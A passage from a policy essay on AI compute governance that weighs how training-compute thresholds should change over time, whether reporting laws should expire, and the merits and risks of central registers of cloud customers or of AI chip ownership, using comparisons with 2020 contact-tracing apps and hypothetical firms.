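Egan and Heim recommended regular reviews of the threshold because the technology changes quickly. Ansari writes that the computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months, which would make it 16 times larger after two years. A threshold meant to cover only the largest models would have to rise with it. But Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, so a threshold meant to cover every model with that ability would have to fall from 10^25 to about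 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. Legislators have to decide which models the threshold should cover before anyone can say whether it is out of date.

An end date is harder to choose for compute reporting than it was for the apps, because DP-3T's designers could expect the epidemic to end, and nobody expects large-scale computing to end. The law could instead expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it, with a published evaluation due before the vote. Without an expiry date, the scheme could outlast the risk that justified it, and officials would keep finding new uses for the records. If a customer did not match, providers would delete the information they had gathered for the check, except what they need for billing or other legal duties.

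### The case for a central register

A government could avoid much of this complexity by collecting the records itself. A contribution to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, written in spring 2026 by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a strong case for having cloud providers verify their customers and report their identities to the federal government. The writer cites Shenzhen University, whose use of advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. The writer argues that such reporting would not be surveillance, because the government would see who the customers are but not the content of their work, and banks already report to the authorities in a similar way.

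*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that providers log all use under each customer's identity and let regulators inspect the logs. A central register of these records would identify Orchard with a single sum and no new cryptography. Officials could also use it to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the scheme began, which England's unlinked data packets often made impossible. If the register covered only the largest customers, it would hold records mostly about companies, whereas a central contact-tracing server could reveal the private lives of millions of people. The case for central records is therefore considerably stronger for compute reporting than it was for contact tracing in 2020.

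The main reply is that the register itself would be dangerous. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a regulator with such information would know a great deal about the most advanced AI projects and would be a "uniquely attractive target" for spies. Staff who left the regulator for a competitor could also do damage. If the reports revealed how to build more capable models, they could speed up the spread of the technology they were meant to control. The register could also end up being used for other purposes, as Singapore's contact data was, and deleting it later would not undo a leak.

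The comparison with banks supports the register less than it seems to. As the Issues in Science and Technology piece says, banks collect information on their customers and flag suspicious activity, which is closer to reporting matches than to sending the government a full customer list. The Shenzhen case doesn't clearly require a register either. If Amazon had been required to check its customers against a published criterion and report matches, it could have found a Chinese university. The check could have failed if the university had rented the chips through someone else, but then a register would also have contained the wrong name.

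A register of chips is easier to defend than a register of customers. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, an online proposal, would have an international non-profit record who owns AI chips. It argues that otherwise nobody can be confident that developers are reporting all their training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that chipmakers and sellers report each transfer, and that the rules might cover only certain chips or large quantities to protect individuals. Such a register would show that North owns 10,000 H200s, which an inspector needs to know to check whether North's records add up, but it wouldn't show what Larkspur or Pinewood rents.

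It would not find Orchard, which owns no chips. To find Orchard, the authority would still need the joint computation or a list of large customers' totals. The list would be much quicker to set up, so a government in a hurry might start with it. It could then limit the list to customers who exceed a third of the threshold at any one of the three providers, add their use at the other two, and delete the entry of anyone whose total is below the threshold.
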